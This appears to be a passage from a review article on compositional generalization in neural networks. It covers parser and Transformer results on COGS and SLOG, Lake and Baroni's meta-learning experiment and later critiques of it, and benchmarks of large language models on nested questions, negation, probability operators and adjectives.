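None of the Transformers got a logical form right if it was longer than the longest one in training, which had 229 tokens (words and symbols). T5 also got most deeply nested sentences wrong, even when their logical forms were within that length. It got 37 percent of these right for prepositional phrases, 17.7 percent for clauses and none for center embedding, while the AM parser got all of them right.

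The parser's built-in rules also limited it to the structures its designers had provided for. It got every sentence wrong in two categories, relative clauses like "the cat that Emma gave a cake to" and questions that reach into another clause. In "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", the link between "what" and "saw" crosses the main verb, and the version that Li and colleagues used cannot represent crossing links.

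### How much is due to the notation?

In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts argued that incidental features of COGS's logical forms accounted for much of the apparent failure. COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected string exactly, although two strings can have the same meaning. For "What did the baby eat?", these two are equivalent:

- eat.theme(x₄, ?) AND eat.agent(x₄, x₃) AND baby(x₃)
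- eat.agent(x₃, x₆) AND eat.theme(x₃, ?) AND baby(x₆)

SLOG's main scores don't count such differences as errors. This raises T5's score on questions about the direct object of verbs like "give" from 47.2 to 98.5 percent.

The numbering causes another problem. Prepositional phrases modify only objects in COGS's training data, so the words in them always come late in the sentence and have high numbers. In the test, the phrases modify subjects and their words have lower numbers, so a network can fail because of the numbering alone. The standalone phrases in SLOG's training set are meant to reduce this effect.

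Wu, Manning and Potts released a revised dataset, ReCOGS, that removes redundant symbols and scores answers by meaning. Bruns (2025) reports in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* that Wu et al.'s baseline Transformer scored 88.6 percent overall on the version that keeps the position numbers, but only 19.7 percent on prepositional phrases that move from object to subject. The better notation therefore makes the task easier but leaves a large gap in structural generalization.

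A simpler notation can also lose information. One popular variable-free notation represents "A cat wanted to sleep" as want(agent = cat, xcomp = sleep(agent = cat)). Li and colleagues point out that this expression could equally mean that the cat wanted a different cat to sleep, so they recommend the original notation. Drozdov and colleagues' prompting method scored about 99 percent on COGS, but it used the variable-free notation.

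### Missing structural bias

Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, argue that ordinary networks lack a bias toward structure, meaning a built-in preference for learning structural rules. They compared two compositional parsers, the AM parser and LeAR, with all published networks that translate COGS sentences directly into strings. They also trained BART, a Transformer pretrained on large amounts of text.

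| Percent correct on COGS | Phrase moves to subject | Nested clauses | Nested phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| AM parser | 78 | 100 | 99 |
| LeAR | 93 | 100 | 99 |

BART scored 99 percent on most lexical types, so it had learned the words and the notation. Weißenhorn and colleagues then gave it the correct grammatical tree of each sentence as input, and it still scored no more than 8 percent on any structural type. When they trained it to produce the trees instead of logical forms, it scored 1, 4 and 8 percent on the three structural types, so its difficulty with them is not specific to meaning. A parser designed to build trees scored 84, 95 and 98 percent.

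For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", BART produced a logical form meaning roughly that the baby screamed the tray on the house. It had reused the familiar subject-verb-object pattern, which does not fit "scream". The AM parser also got this sentence wrong, with a logical form in which the house screamed.

The AM parser's scores in the table depended on its rules and also on word vectors from BERT, information about the distance between words, and the training set with a hundred examples of each new word. With none of these three additions, it scored 59.9 percent overall on COGS, lower than several ordinary networks, mainly because it put the wrong words in the right structures.

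Training can also supply some of the missing bias. Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, first trained T5 to rearrange the grammatical structure of sentences and then trained it on SLOG. T5 otherwise fails on center embedding of five or more levels. Two versions of the method raised its score there by 8 and 14 percentage points, though it remained far from mastering the category.

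### A Transformer program written by hand

These failures do not show that Transformers cannot do the task. Bruns wrote a program for ReCOGS in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer. In principle, a compiler can turn such a program into network weights.

The program labels each word with its possible parts of speech and compares the sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as noun phrase, verb, noun phrase. Separate rules handle prepositional phrases and nested clauses. A crucial rule is that when the program looks for the agent or theme of a verb, it ignores any noun that follows a preposition, so in "The cake on the table burned" it skips "table" and finds "cake".

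Bruns's program answered every question in the ordinary test set correctly and scored 100 percent on 20 of the 21 generalization types. It scored 92.2 percent on the other type, in which prepositional phrases move to the subject, while the trained Transformer scored 19.7 percent. Bruns also worked out which mistakes a program without the crucial rule would make, and this predicted 96 percent of the trained Transformer's errors of one kind.

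The result is good evidence that the main obstacle is learning, not capacity, at least for sentences of limited length and depth. It does not show how a network could learn the rule from the training data. Bruns cites an experiment in which Transformers with up to 32 layers still scored near zero on COGS's structural types, and Lake and Baroni's 2023 meta-learning network also scored zero on them. The program also gets a nearly perfect score using flat patterns and a few special rules, without grammatical trees. This weakens COGS as a test of compositionality, because a high score does not show that a network builds sentences up from nested phrases.

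In *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026) asked, without training a model, which distinctions a learner would have to ignore for the training set to support each test sentence. For example, if a learner treats agents and themes as one category, a noun that occurred only as an agent becomes acceptable as a theme. This step alone raised the share of supported sentences from zero to nearly 100 percent for seven lexical types. For nested prepositional phrases, the share stayed at about 22 percent until they also merged "in", "on" and "beside", which would be too crude for a real grammar. A learner therefore has to find the right level of abstraction without being given it in the training examples.

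### Learned rules and the role of direction

*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, April 2026) describes a system that learns how to combine words. The system reduces BERT's vector for each word to one of 32 codes. It then repeatedly updates each word's state, using only that state and those of the word's two neighbors, with the same learned rule at every position. Finally, it assigns grammatical types much like those in Zettlemoyer and Collins's grammar, and a fixed procedure derives the logical form from these types.

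The system scored 67.3 percent on SLOG, a little below the AM parser, and reached at least 99 percent in 11 of the 17 categories. Its overall score varied by 0.2 points between training runs, compared with 4.3 for the AM parser. People designed its 24 grammatical types, and a rule-based parser supplied its training targets, so the claim that it has no hand-written rules needs qualifying.

Its failures followed a clear pattern. On questions with modified nouns, it scored 41.4 percent, getting all 414 questions about subjects right, including the subjects of passive verbs, and all 586 questions about the objects of active verbs wrong. Wei attributes the wrong answers to a lack of questions in the training data, which is the mistake mentioned above. Since training does include "What did Emma see?", the explanation would have to be narrower, perhaps that verbs like "give" never occur in training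 questions. Wei also says the system failed when a phrase or clause modified the subject of the main verb, because modifiers had occurred only to the right of the verb in training. This explanation fits the dataset better.

Three months later, *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) presented a second system, with 37 hand-written combination rules. "Direction" here means which side of a word its partner is on, not the order in which the system reads the sentence. A noun phrase to the left of an active transitive verb becomes its agent, and one to the right becomes its theme. The AM parser's operations don't distinguish left from right, so its networks have to learn the difference.

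Using the same version of BERT as the AM parser, the second system scored 75.9 percent. It beat the AM parser in all five categories that Wei counts as tests of position, by an average of 29.9 points, but lost in all six nesting categories, by an average of 31.9 points. This fits the idea that direction helps with position, but the systems differ in other ways, and Wei could not remove direction from the rules to test its effect alone.

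Replacing BERT with a larger model, DeBERTa-v3-large, raised the score to 90.7 percent. But two other large models lowered it to about 70 percent, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the grammar. Wei did not test the AM parser with DeBERTa, so the 20-point gap between the two systems is hard to interpret.

### Which categories still fail

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each SLOG category. "Learned rules" is Wei's April system, and "directed rules" is the July system with DeBERTa.

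| Category | T5 | LLaMA | AM parser | Learned rules | Directed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested phrases, 3 levels | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.1 |
| Nested phrases, 5–12 levels | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Nested clauses, 3 levels | 60.9 | 98.1 | 100 | 100 | 81.9 |
| Nested clauses, 5–12 levels | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100 | 100 | 64.8 |
| Center embedding, 3 levels | 64.1 | 50.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
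| Center embedding, 5–12 levels | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Phrase on indirect object | 53.8 | 71.2 | 90.4 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Phrase on subject | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 0 | 94.5 |
| Relative clause on indirect object | 36.6 | 55.0 | 74.4 | 100 | 95.7 |
| Relative clause on subject | 0.2 | 29.5 | 55.8 | 4.7 | 52.0 |
| "The cat that Emma gave a cake to" | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 100 | 97.8 |
| "Who did Noah give the cake to?" | 0.4 | 73.5 | 41.4 | 0 | 99.7 |
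| "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 98.5 | 8.6 | 29.4 | 0 | 99.6 |
| Active subject questions | 98.1 | 93.3 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 91.9 |
| Passive subject questions | 100 | 15.3 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Questions with modified nouns | 36.8 | 20.8 | 55.6 | 41.4 | 84.5 |
| Questions into another clause | 24.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 84.7 |
| All | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 90.7 |

Relative clauses on subjects, as in "The cat that froze smiled", are the only category in which every system does badly. The best score is 61.9 percent, from the directed rules with BERT. The two ordinary Transformers, T5 and LLaMA, also fail on every kind of deep nesting. The learned rules fail on modified subjects and on most questions about objects. The directed rules don't score near zero in any category, but their scores on nested clauses varied by more than 25 points between training runs.

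T5 and LLaMA are small and old by 2026 standards, so their SLOG scores are weak evidence about today's largest models. As with "jump" in SCAN, pretrained models may also have learned the withheld structures from ordinary text. Deep center embedding is a partial exception, because it is so rare in ordinary text that a model has probably not learned it by example. T5 and LLaMA both scored zero on sentences with five or more levels of it.

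## Lake and Baroni's meta-learning experiment of 2023

In 2018 Lake and Baroni suggested that neural networks might learn to combine words systematically if they trained on many small tasks with shared rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Nature, 2023) and reported that a standard Transformer trained this way recombined new words about as well as people do. They concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Other researchers have since found many instructions that the network gets wrong.

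### Seven nonsense words

The task uses seven nonsense words, and the answer to each instruction is a row of colored discs. Each participant received a different pairing of words and meanings. One possible pairing is:

- "dax", "wif", "lug" and "zup" each stand for one disc: red, green, blue and yellow.
- "fep" means "thrice". It follows a color word and repeats its disc three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
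- "blicket" means "surround". It stands between two color words and puts the first on both sides of the second, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "kiki" means "after". It stands between two phrases and swaps their order, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

"After" can join phrases that contain the other two functions, and it then applies last. Take "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", or "red surround yellow after yellow thrice":

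1. "After" divides the instruction into "red surround yellow" and "yellow thrice".
2. "Red surround yellow" gives red yellow red.
3. "Yellow thrice" gives yellow yellow yellow.
4. "After" puts the second part first: yellow yellow yellow red yellow red.

The learner never sees these rules or the English translations. It gets 14 instructions with their answers and has to work out the answers to ten new ones. In the 14 examples, "zup" occurs only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN's training set.

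### What people got right and wrong

The 2018 paper had assumed that people would pass such a test. Lake, Linzen and Baroni checked this in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019) with thirty people recruited online. The participants learned three functions from two examples each and then had to combine all three. The examples stayed on the screen, so memory did not limit their performance.

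People answered 80.7 percent of the new instructions correctly, and 72.5 percent of those whose answer was longer than any in the examples. Standard recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never got more than 2.5 percent right. The human figures exclude five people who failed attention checks and another 13 percent of the data, from stages where a participant did not reproduce the examples. With nothing excluded, accuracy was 72.0 percent.

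The errors followed patterns. In 24.4 percent of them, people translated word by word and gave one disc for each word, as if "thrice" were a color. In 23.3 percent of the errors on instructions with "after", they left the two parts in their original order. Both mistakes follow from assumptions that often hold in real languages, where many words name things and speakers tend to mention events in the order they happened.

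Another 29 people guessed the answers to seven instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen gave answers that fit three assumptions at once: one disc per word, discs in the same order as the words, and a different answer for each instruction.

### Training on 100,000 small grammars

In ordinary training a network can store a word's meaning in its weights, because the meaning never changes. Lake and Baroni changed the meanings constantly, so that the network had to learn how to learn them. Researchers call this approach meta-learning, and Lake and Baroni named their version meta-learning for compositionality. One round of training, called an episode, works as follows:

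1. A program invents a grammar. It picks four words at random to stand for colors and three to serve as functions. Each function takes one or two arguments and arranges copies of them in some order, producing from two to eight pieces.
2. The program uses this grammar to generate 14 study examples with answers, and ten queries.
3. It packs one query and all the study examples into a single input sequence, with special symbols to mark the boundaries.
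4. The network produces an answer, and training shifts the weights to bring it closer to the target answer.

In one such grammar, "lug" is a function that takes a color word u and a phrase x and produces x u x u u. If "dax" is purple and "wif" is green, "dax lug wif" gives green purple green purple purple. In the next grammar, "lug" may be a color. Because the meaning of "lug" varies across the 100,000 grammars, the network can reduce its errors only by working out the meaning from the examples in its input. The program also includes the study examples as queries, which trains the network to find and copy an answer it has been given.

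The grammar from the human experiment did not occur in training, and Lake and Baroni kept the network's weights fixed when they tested it on that grammar. The network could therefore learn about the new grammar only while processing the input, as large language models do in in-context learning. However, it is much smaller than those models, with about 1.4 million weights. It can give new meanings to the eight words in its fixed vocabulary, but it cannot process any others.

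Lake and Baroni wanted the network to make human mistakes too. In a fifth of the training queries, they replaced the correct answer with a typical human error, either a word-by-word translation or an answer that could swap a function's two arguments. They also trained a version they called "algebraic" on correct answers only.

### The network's scores

Lake and Baroni trained the network ten times and analyzed the most systematic run. When they took its most probable answer to each of the ten queries, all were correct. The same Transformer, trained on the 14 examples without meta-learning, got none right. To compare the network with people, who vary in their answers, they also sampled answers according to the probabilities it assigned:

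| Percent | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct when the answer is longer than any example | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Errors that translate word by word | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Errors with "after" that keep the original order | 23.3 | 13.8 |

The similar accuracy is less impressive because Lake and Baroni set the share of wrong answers in training to match the human error rate. They also compared how well different models predicted people's actual answers, using log-likelihood, where numbers closer to zero are better. The network scored −358.1, and a symbolic program that used the correct grammar and made the same kinds of mistakes as people scored −357.2. A set of rules with occasional errors therefore described people's answers about as well as the network did.

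The network did clearly better on the guessing task, scoring −693.1, against −1,008.5 for a symbolic program built on the three assumptions. But the network had trained on other participants' guesses, while the program could not adjust to any pattern beyond those assumptions.

### The method on SCAN and COGS

To apply the method to SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of the words in the ordinary training commands from one episode to the next. "Jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in another, and the network had to infer which from ten study examples. At test time every word had its usual meaning. The network got 99.78 percent of the "jump" commands right, while the same Transformer without meta-learning got less than 1 percent right.

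On COGS, the method raised accuracy on the 18 lexical types from 93.9 to 99.1 percent. It got every sentence of the three structural types wrong, and every command in SCAN's length split. These results are unsurprising, since shuffling the words lets a network practice with new words but not with new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni describe the failures as a lack of productivity, which they consider largely separate from the systematicity they claimed.

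Lake and Baroni also supplied some of the knowledge themselves. For COGS, they sorted the words into classes such as common nouns and proper nouns and shuffled meanings only within a class, but they did not tell the network which English noun went with which symbol in the logical form.

### One hundred new instructions

The human experiment contained only ten queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept its grammar and its 14 examples, had a program generate 100 other instructions, and gave them to the algebraic version of the network, which had the best scores. They tried each instruction with every assignment of words to meanings. The network got the same 51 instructions right and the same 25 wrong under every assignment. Its success on the other 24 depended on the assignment.

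They then examined the instruction worked through above, "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", with various colors in place of red and yellow. The network answered correctly in 46 percent of 4,320 assignments. In 24 percent, it answered as if "surround" applied to everything after it. In the remaining 30 percent, its answer fit no possible reading of the instruction.

Lake and Baroni's original queries had included the very similar "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", and the network had answered it correctly. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare the network to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The original query was easier in one respect, however, because the answer is six yellow discs even if the network wrongly applies "surround" to the whole rest of the instruction. A correct answer therefore could not show whether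 the network had grouped the words correctly.

The network's accuracy varied with the color of the discs, which should make no difference. When the word that occurred only by itself in the examples stood for yellow, the network got 16 percent of the assignments right, compared with 62 percent for green. Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the study examples might be responsible. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy to 41 percent for yellow and to 64 percent overall, so the order was part of the problem. Sensitivity to the order is also unsystematic, since the order carries no information about the grammar.

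### Repeating a word once, four times or nine times

Goodale and Mascarenhas also replaced "thrice" with other numbers of repetitions. Every function in training had produced between two and eight pieces. The network could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or to output it once, unchanged. It failed even when the query was one of the study examples and the answer was already in its input. Between two and eight, accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose, in line with how rare such long rules were in the training grammars.

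Lake and Baroni had acknowledged that their method does not automatically cover forms of generalization absent from the network's training, so a limit at eight discs is no surprise. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. One network, whose training included functions that produced three pieces and five pieces but none that produced four, could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times.

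This result bears most directly on Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 demand for an explanation of why people do not have such gaps. If practice alone makes a network systematic, its gaps depend on what it practiced. A person who has learned to do something three times or five times does not need separate practice to do it four times.

### How new were the test grammars?

Lake and Baroni monitored training with 200 grammars that the network had not been trained on. Woydt and colleagues found that, apart from the words and colors assigned, 179 of these grammars used the same three function patterns as some training grammar. The network could therefore do well on most of them by recognizing a pattern from training and filling in the new words.

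Lake and Baroni also ran the network ten times on every query and found that its accuracy varied a great deal between grammars, with the three lowest scores at 41, 52 and 54 percent. The grammar with the lowest accuracy had one word for "twice" and another for "thrice". "Thrice" appeared in several examples, but "twice" appeared in only one, where it followed a color word and "thrice" and the answer was six discs. Since "thrice" accounts for three discs, "twice" must double them. The network often treated "twice" as "thrice".

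Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the network, which scored 95.2 percent on the same 200 grammars. More than three quarters of the training queries applied at most one function, so that score is little evidence of whether the network can combine functions. Accuracy on new queries also fell from 98.4 to 64.5 percent as query length rose from two to eight words, though these lengths were all within the training range.

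They then tested which kinds of novelty the network could handle. In one test, they paired a function's familiar argument pattern with an output pattern that had appeared in training only with other argument patterns. The network got 95 percent right, about the same as for entirely familiar rules. It got only 13 to 45 percent right when a rule changed a feature common to all the training grammars, for instance by moving the function word to an unfamiliar position or leaving one argument out of the answer. The study examples demonstrated both kinds of rule equally often.

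### Both parts right and the whole wrong

Another of Willkomm and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with Lake and Baroni's conclusion, because it stayed within the forms and lengths used in training. It used two functions, one that reverses the order of its two arguments, as "after" does, and one that keeps the order, as "and" does in SCAN. The study examples showed how the two combine in either order, and the network could reproduce every example.

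Each query chained three functions, "after", "and" and "after" again, and the network answered none of these queries correctly. When the researchers asked for the inner and outer parts of the chain as separate queries, it answered both correctly in 98.8 percent of cases. It also answered every chain of three "after"s correctly. In about 80 percent of the original queries, it gave the answer for three "after"s, apparently treating the middle function as another "after".

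The algebraic version that Lake and Baroni released failed in the same way, so the human-like errors in the training data are not the cause. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that the network substitutes new words into structures it knows rather than inferring rules. Their experiments fit that explanation well, though they tested only the network's behavior and did not look for rules inside it.

### Should people be the standard?

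Lake and Baroni called their best run perfectly systematic on the ten queries, but they stress that people sometimes depart from the rules, and their goal was to match human behavior, including its errors. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) defend this standard more generally in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They argue that neural networks do about as well as people on the same tests of compositionality. In their view, symbolic rules describe the problem that people and networks have to solve, and a network that approximates the rules may be a better account of how people solve it. They accept that a gap between networks and people remains, but consider it smaller than ever. Their article does not discuss the instructions that had produced failures in Goodale and Mascarenhas's tests.

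Goodale and Mascarenhas reject this defense for two reasons. First, a person may stumble over a sentence because of distraction or an unpleasant memory and still have the ability to understand it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge concerned that ability, so imitating people's mistakes does not answer it. Second, Lake and Baroni tested people only on the original ten queries, so nobody knows how people would do on the other instructions, although Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that they would have no trouble with the missing four repetitions. Willkomm and colleagues also note that human performance on their hardest tests is unknown.

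The comparison with people therefore supports Lake and Baroni for the queries they used. No one has yet given human participants the instructions that produced the later failures, so we don't know whether people would fail too. But it would be surprising if people who could follow an instruction about green discs failed when the discs were yellow.

Unlike the network, the human participants had not practiced on 100,000 artificial grammars. Lake and Baroni agree that children do not learn this way, but they think some kind of practice matters, since children get better at combining functions between infancy and preschool age. Learning systematicity through practice would be an alternative to Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation, in which the structure of the mind guarantees it from the start. The experiment shows that practice can produce much of the systematic behavior, but its artificial training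 is poor evidence about how children acquire it.

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, identified the components a small Transformer uses to infer a rule from examples and apply it. They confirmed the components' role by disabling them, described the mechanism in a form like a computer program, and then changed the network's answers in predictable ways by editing its internal activity. Their account explains how one trained network works, but not why training should always produce a network that works that way.

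### Language models on similar tasks

In 2023 Lake and Baroni gave their task to GPT-4, a large language model with far broader training than their small network. It got 58 percent right, according to the figure Goodale and Mascarenhas cite from the paper's supplement. This was well below the human score, and Lake and Baroni called systematicity a challenge, or at least an open question, for such models.

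*Compositional-ARC* (2025), a later comparison by Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, replaced words with small grids of colored objects. An object's shape, its color and the presence of a particular neighbor can each trigger a change, such as a rotation, a shift or a reflection. If L-shaped objects move down and green objects flip over, a green L-shaped object should do both. The 12 study examples show single changes and pairs of changes, and the test requires all three together.

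| Model | All three changes, after examples of one or two | All three changes, after three examples of the same combination |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with meta-learning | 78.3% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 22.3% |
| o3-mini | 0.5% | 64.0% |

o3-mini could often infer a combined change from examples of it, but almost never from the separate changes. The small network, with 5.7 million weights, had trained on about 83,000 such puzzles, while the language models saw only the examples in the prompt. When Mondorf and colleagues left out the examples of paired changes, the small network's average accuracy over four ways of dividing the data fell from 86.7 to 21.0 percent.

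A language model with 8 billion weights, specialized in grid puzzles, scored 0.7 percent at first. After brief further training on the study examples of the test puzzles, it scored 78.2 percent, about the same as the small network. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform.

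## Large language models and the meaning of new sentences

Lake and Baroni could choose exactly what their small network was trained on, but a large language model is trained on a vast amount of text, most of which its testers have never seen. Testers can first check that the model understands the parts of a question, and only then ask about the whole. *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) did this with questions about DBpedia, a public database of facts from Wikipedia.

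### CompoST: from known parts to whole questions

Schmidt and colleagues test systematicity, and they count a model as understanding a question if it writes a correct database query for it. Two of their questions are:

- "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?"
- "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?"

A model that can translate both has everything it needs for a longer question, which adds "and parent of Malia Obama" to the end of the second one. The query for this longer question asks for a person x who meets three conditions:

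- Marian Shields Robinson has a child y.
- y has the spouse x.
- Malia Obama has the parent x.

The largest questions contain nine such relations, in three chains of three. For each large question, a program also generated all the smaller questions it contains. Schmidt and colleagues built three datasets of 2,803 questions each, which differ in how much of a large question the training set covers. In the easy dataset, training questions contain up to 75 percent of the relations in the full question, or six of nine. The limit is 50 percent in the medium dataset and 25 percent in the hard one, though never less than two relations. The test set consists of the largest questions left over.

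They tested Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights), Phi-4, Qwen2.5-Coder, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o-mini in more than 400 experiments. To score an answer, they ran the model's query and the correct query on DBpedia and compared the results by F1, which combines precision and recall. If the right answer is two people and the model's query returns only one, precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 2 · 1 · 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The table gives the best average F1 on the test questions for each method.

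| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Instructions and worked examples | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Further training on the smaller questions | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| All the parts in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| All the parts in the prompt, after further training | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The scores in the top two rows are weak evidence about composition, because the models often failed on the parts as well. On the hard dataset, the best model with worked examples reached only 0.51 on questions with a single relation, apparently because it had not learned how DBpedia names things.

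Further training removed that problem. GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on the questions it had trained on, so it had learned the parts, but its scores still fell to 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09 on the larger ones. After training on at most two relations, it could handle three conditions side by side, but it scored only 0.01 on three chains of three relations.

The bottom two rows are the best evidence for the critics. In those tests, the prompt contained up to ten smaller questions with their queries, which together supplied every relation the model needed, but no score exceeded 0.57.

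Schmidt and colleagues also computed a stricter score, which credits a right answer only if the model also answered all the smaller questions inside it correctly. A model loses points when it gets the parts right and the whole wrong. The further-trained GPT-4o-mini scored 0.31, 0.22 and 0.10 on this measure, and no model scored above 0.57, even with the parts in the prompt.

One weakness of the test is that its test questions are nearly always longer than its training questions, so it measures productivity along with systematicity. SCAN's length split had already shown that networks have trouble with longer outputs. Another is that the English is sometimes ambiguous, and nobody gave the questions to people. "The child of Marian Shields Robinson and parent of Malia Obama" describes Michelle Obama, so the longer question could be asking for the spouse of that one person. Both readings lead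 to Barack Obama, but they require different queries, and in other questions the answers could differ.

### "Amber's parent's friend"

In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) did compare models with people, on a simpler kind of nesting. Their prompt lists six people and states who is whose friend, enemy, parent and child. It then gives a worked example and asks a question such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" The answer is a name, Felicia, in one version of the task and a formula, friend(parent(amber)), in the other.

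On questions with two relations, five models averaged 93.0 percent and 32 people recruited online averaged 77.0 percent. The people were better at naming the person (82.8 percent) than at writing the formula (71.1 percent). Across questions with two to five relations, the models averaged 95.0 percent on the formula and 79.8 percent on the name.

Evelo and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' lack of contact with the things words refer to. They also mention a simpler explanation for part of it, which is that a model can write friend(parent(amber)) by rearranging the words of the question, without consulting the facts. When arbitrary letters replaced the names and relations, so that "Amber" might be h and "friend" x, the models' average score over both tasks fell from 95.1 to 79.7 percent.

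The models also became less accurate as the questions included more relations. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1 percent with two relations to 92.8 percent with five. Llama 3.3, which had produced most of the best prompting results on CompoST, fell from 88.4 to 68.8 percent. Llama 3.3 can evidently follow nested relations when the prompt states the facts plainly, but it makes more errors with each added relation. The human figure is a rough guide, since each person answered only eight such questions, none with more than two relations.

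### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Negation was the hard case for Socher and colleagues' sentiment network in 2013, and it is still difficult for language models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing datasets, producing about 105,000 pairs of original and negated questions. They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?"

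GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52.0 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7 percent. The rate for six open models ranged from 37.4 percent (Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights) to 71.1 percent (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion). When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

In a compositional account, "not" takes the condition "is the capital of Spain" and returns the opposite condition, which every city except Madrid meets. Being able to name the capital should therefore help a model name a city that is not the capital. Yoon and colleagues found instead that the more confident models had been in their original answer, the more often they repeated it when the question was negated.

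To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the inside of several open models. In Gemma 3, the word "not" weakens recall of the original answer and strengthens a favorite answer of the same kind, such as Paris. This works unless the original answer is too strong or is itself the favorite. They then trained a version of Gemma 3 to shift its preferences further when the original answer was stronger. The share of changed answers rose from 58.1 to 96.6 percent on the dataset used for training and from 46.9 to 85.0 percent on the other five. The failure is therefore common, but the network's design does not make it inevitable.

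Yoon and colleagues did not measure how people answer these questions. Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a helpful reader might take the "not" for a typing mistake. That explanation is less convincing for "by no means".

### "Probably", "might" and "must"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested whether 29 models recognize what follows from uncertain statements. If Savir must be at the party, it follows that Savir is probably there. But if Savir will probably be at the party and Ashwin probably will too, it does not follow that they will probably both be there. If each has a 60 percent chance of coming and they decide independently, the chance that both come is only 36 percent.

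Many models tended to answer yes, or to answer no, whatever the question. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights got 54.8 percent right overall by answering yes almost every time. Hasan and colleagues therefore scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes or on those whose correct answer is no, whichever was lower. Always giving the same answer scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. Only nine models beat guessing. Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights scored highest at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.455.

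The low scores of the strongest models come mostly from the negated questions, and some of those are doubtful tests. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" sounds like an invitation to agree, an ambiguity that Hasan and colleagues acknowledge. Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5 percent right when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 17.5 percent when it used "not correct" or "not valid". The answer key also counts "yes" as the right answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" when the premise is that he might be there. That premise leaves the question open, so a careful reader would not say yes.

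The models did better on questions without negation. Gemma 4 accepted 97.7 percent of the valid inferences and rejected 98.0 percent of the invalid ones. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 89.2 and 87.0 percent. Sonnet 4.6 accepted nearly all the valid inferences but also about a third of the invalid ones. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, and they did not test people.

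### "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?"

Language models can be compared directly with people on adjectives such as "fake", whose effect depends on the noun. A counterfeit watch is still a watch, but a fake gun is not a gun. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2025) uses a collection of 798 adjective–noun pairs for which people had rated, on a five-point scale, whether, for instance, a fake gun is still a gun. Of these pairs, 180, including "counterfeit scarf" and "fake reef", never occur in C4, a large collection of web text.

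People disagree about many of these pairs, so the comparison is between the full distribution of human ratings and the model's. A distance of 0 means that the two are identical. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was 0.17 from the human ratings, both overall and on the 180 pairs missing from C4. A fresh sample drawn from the human ratings was about 0.05 from them, so the model was not as close to people as people are to one another, but it did no worse on new pairs than on familiar ones.

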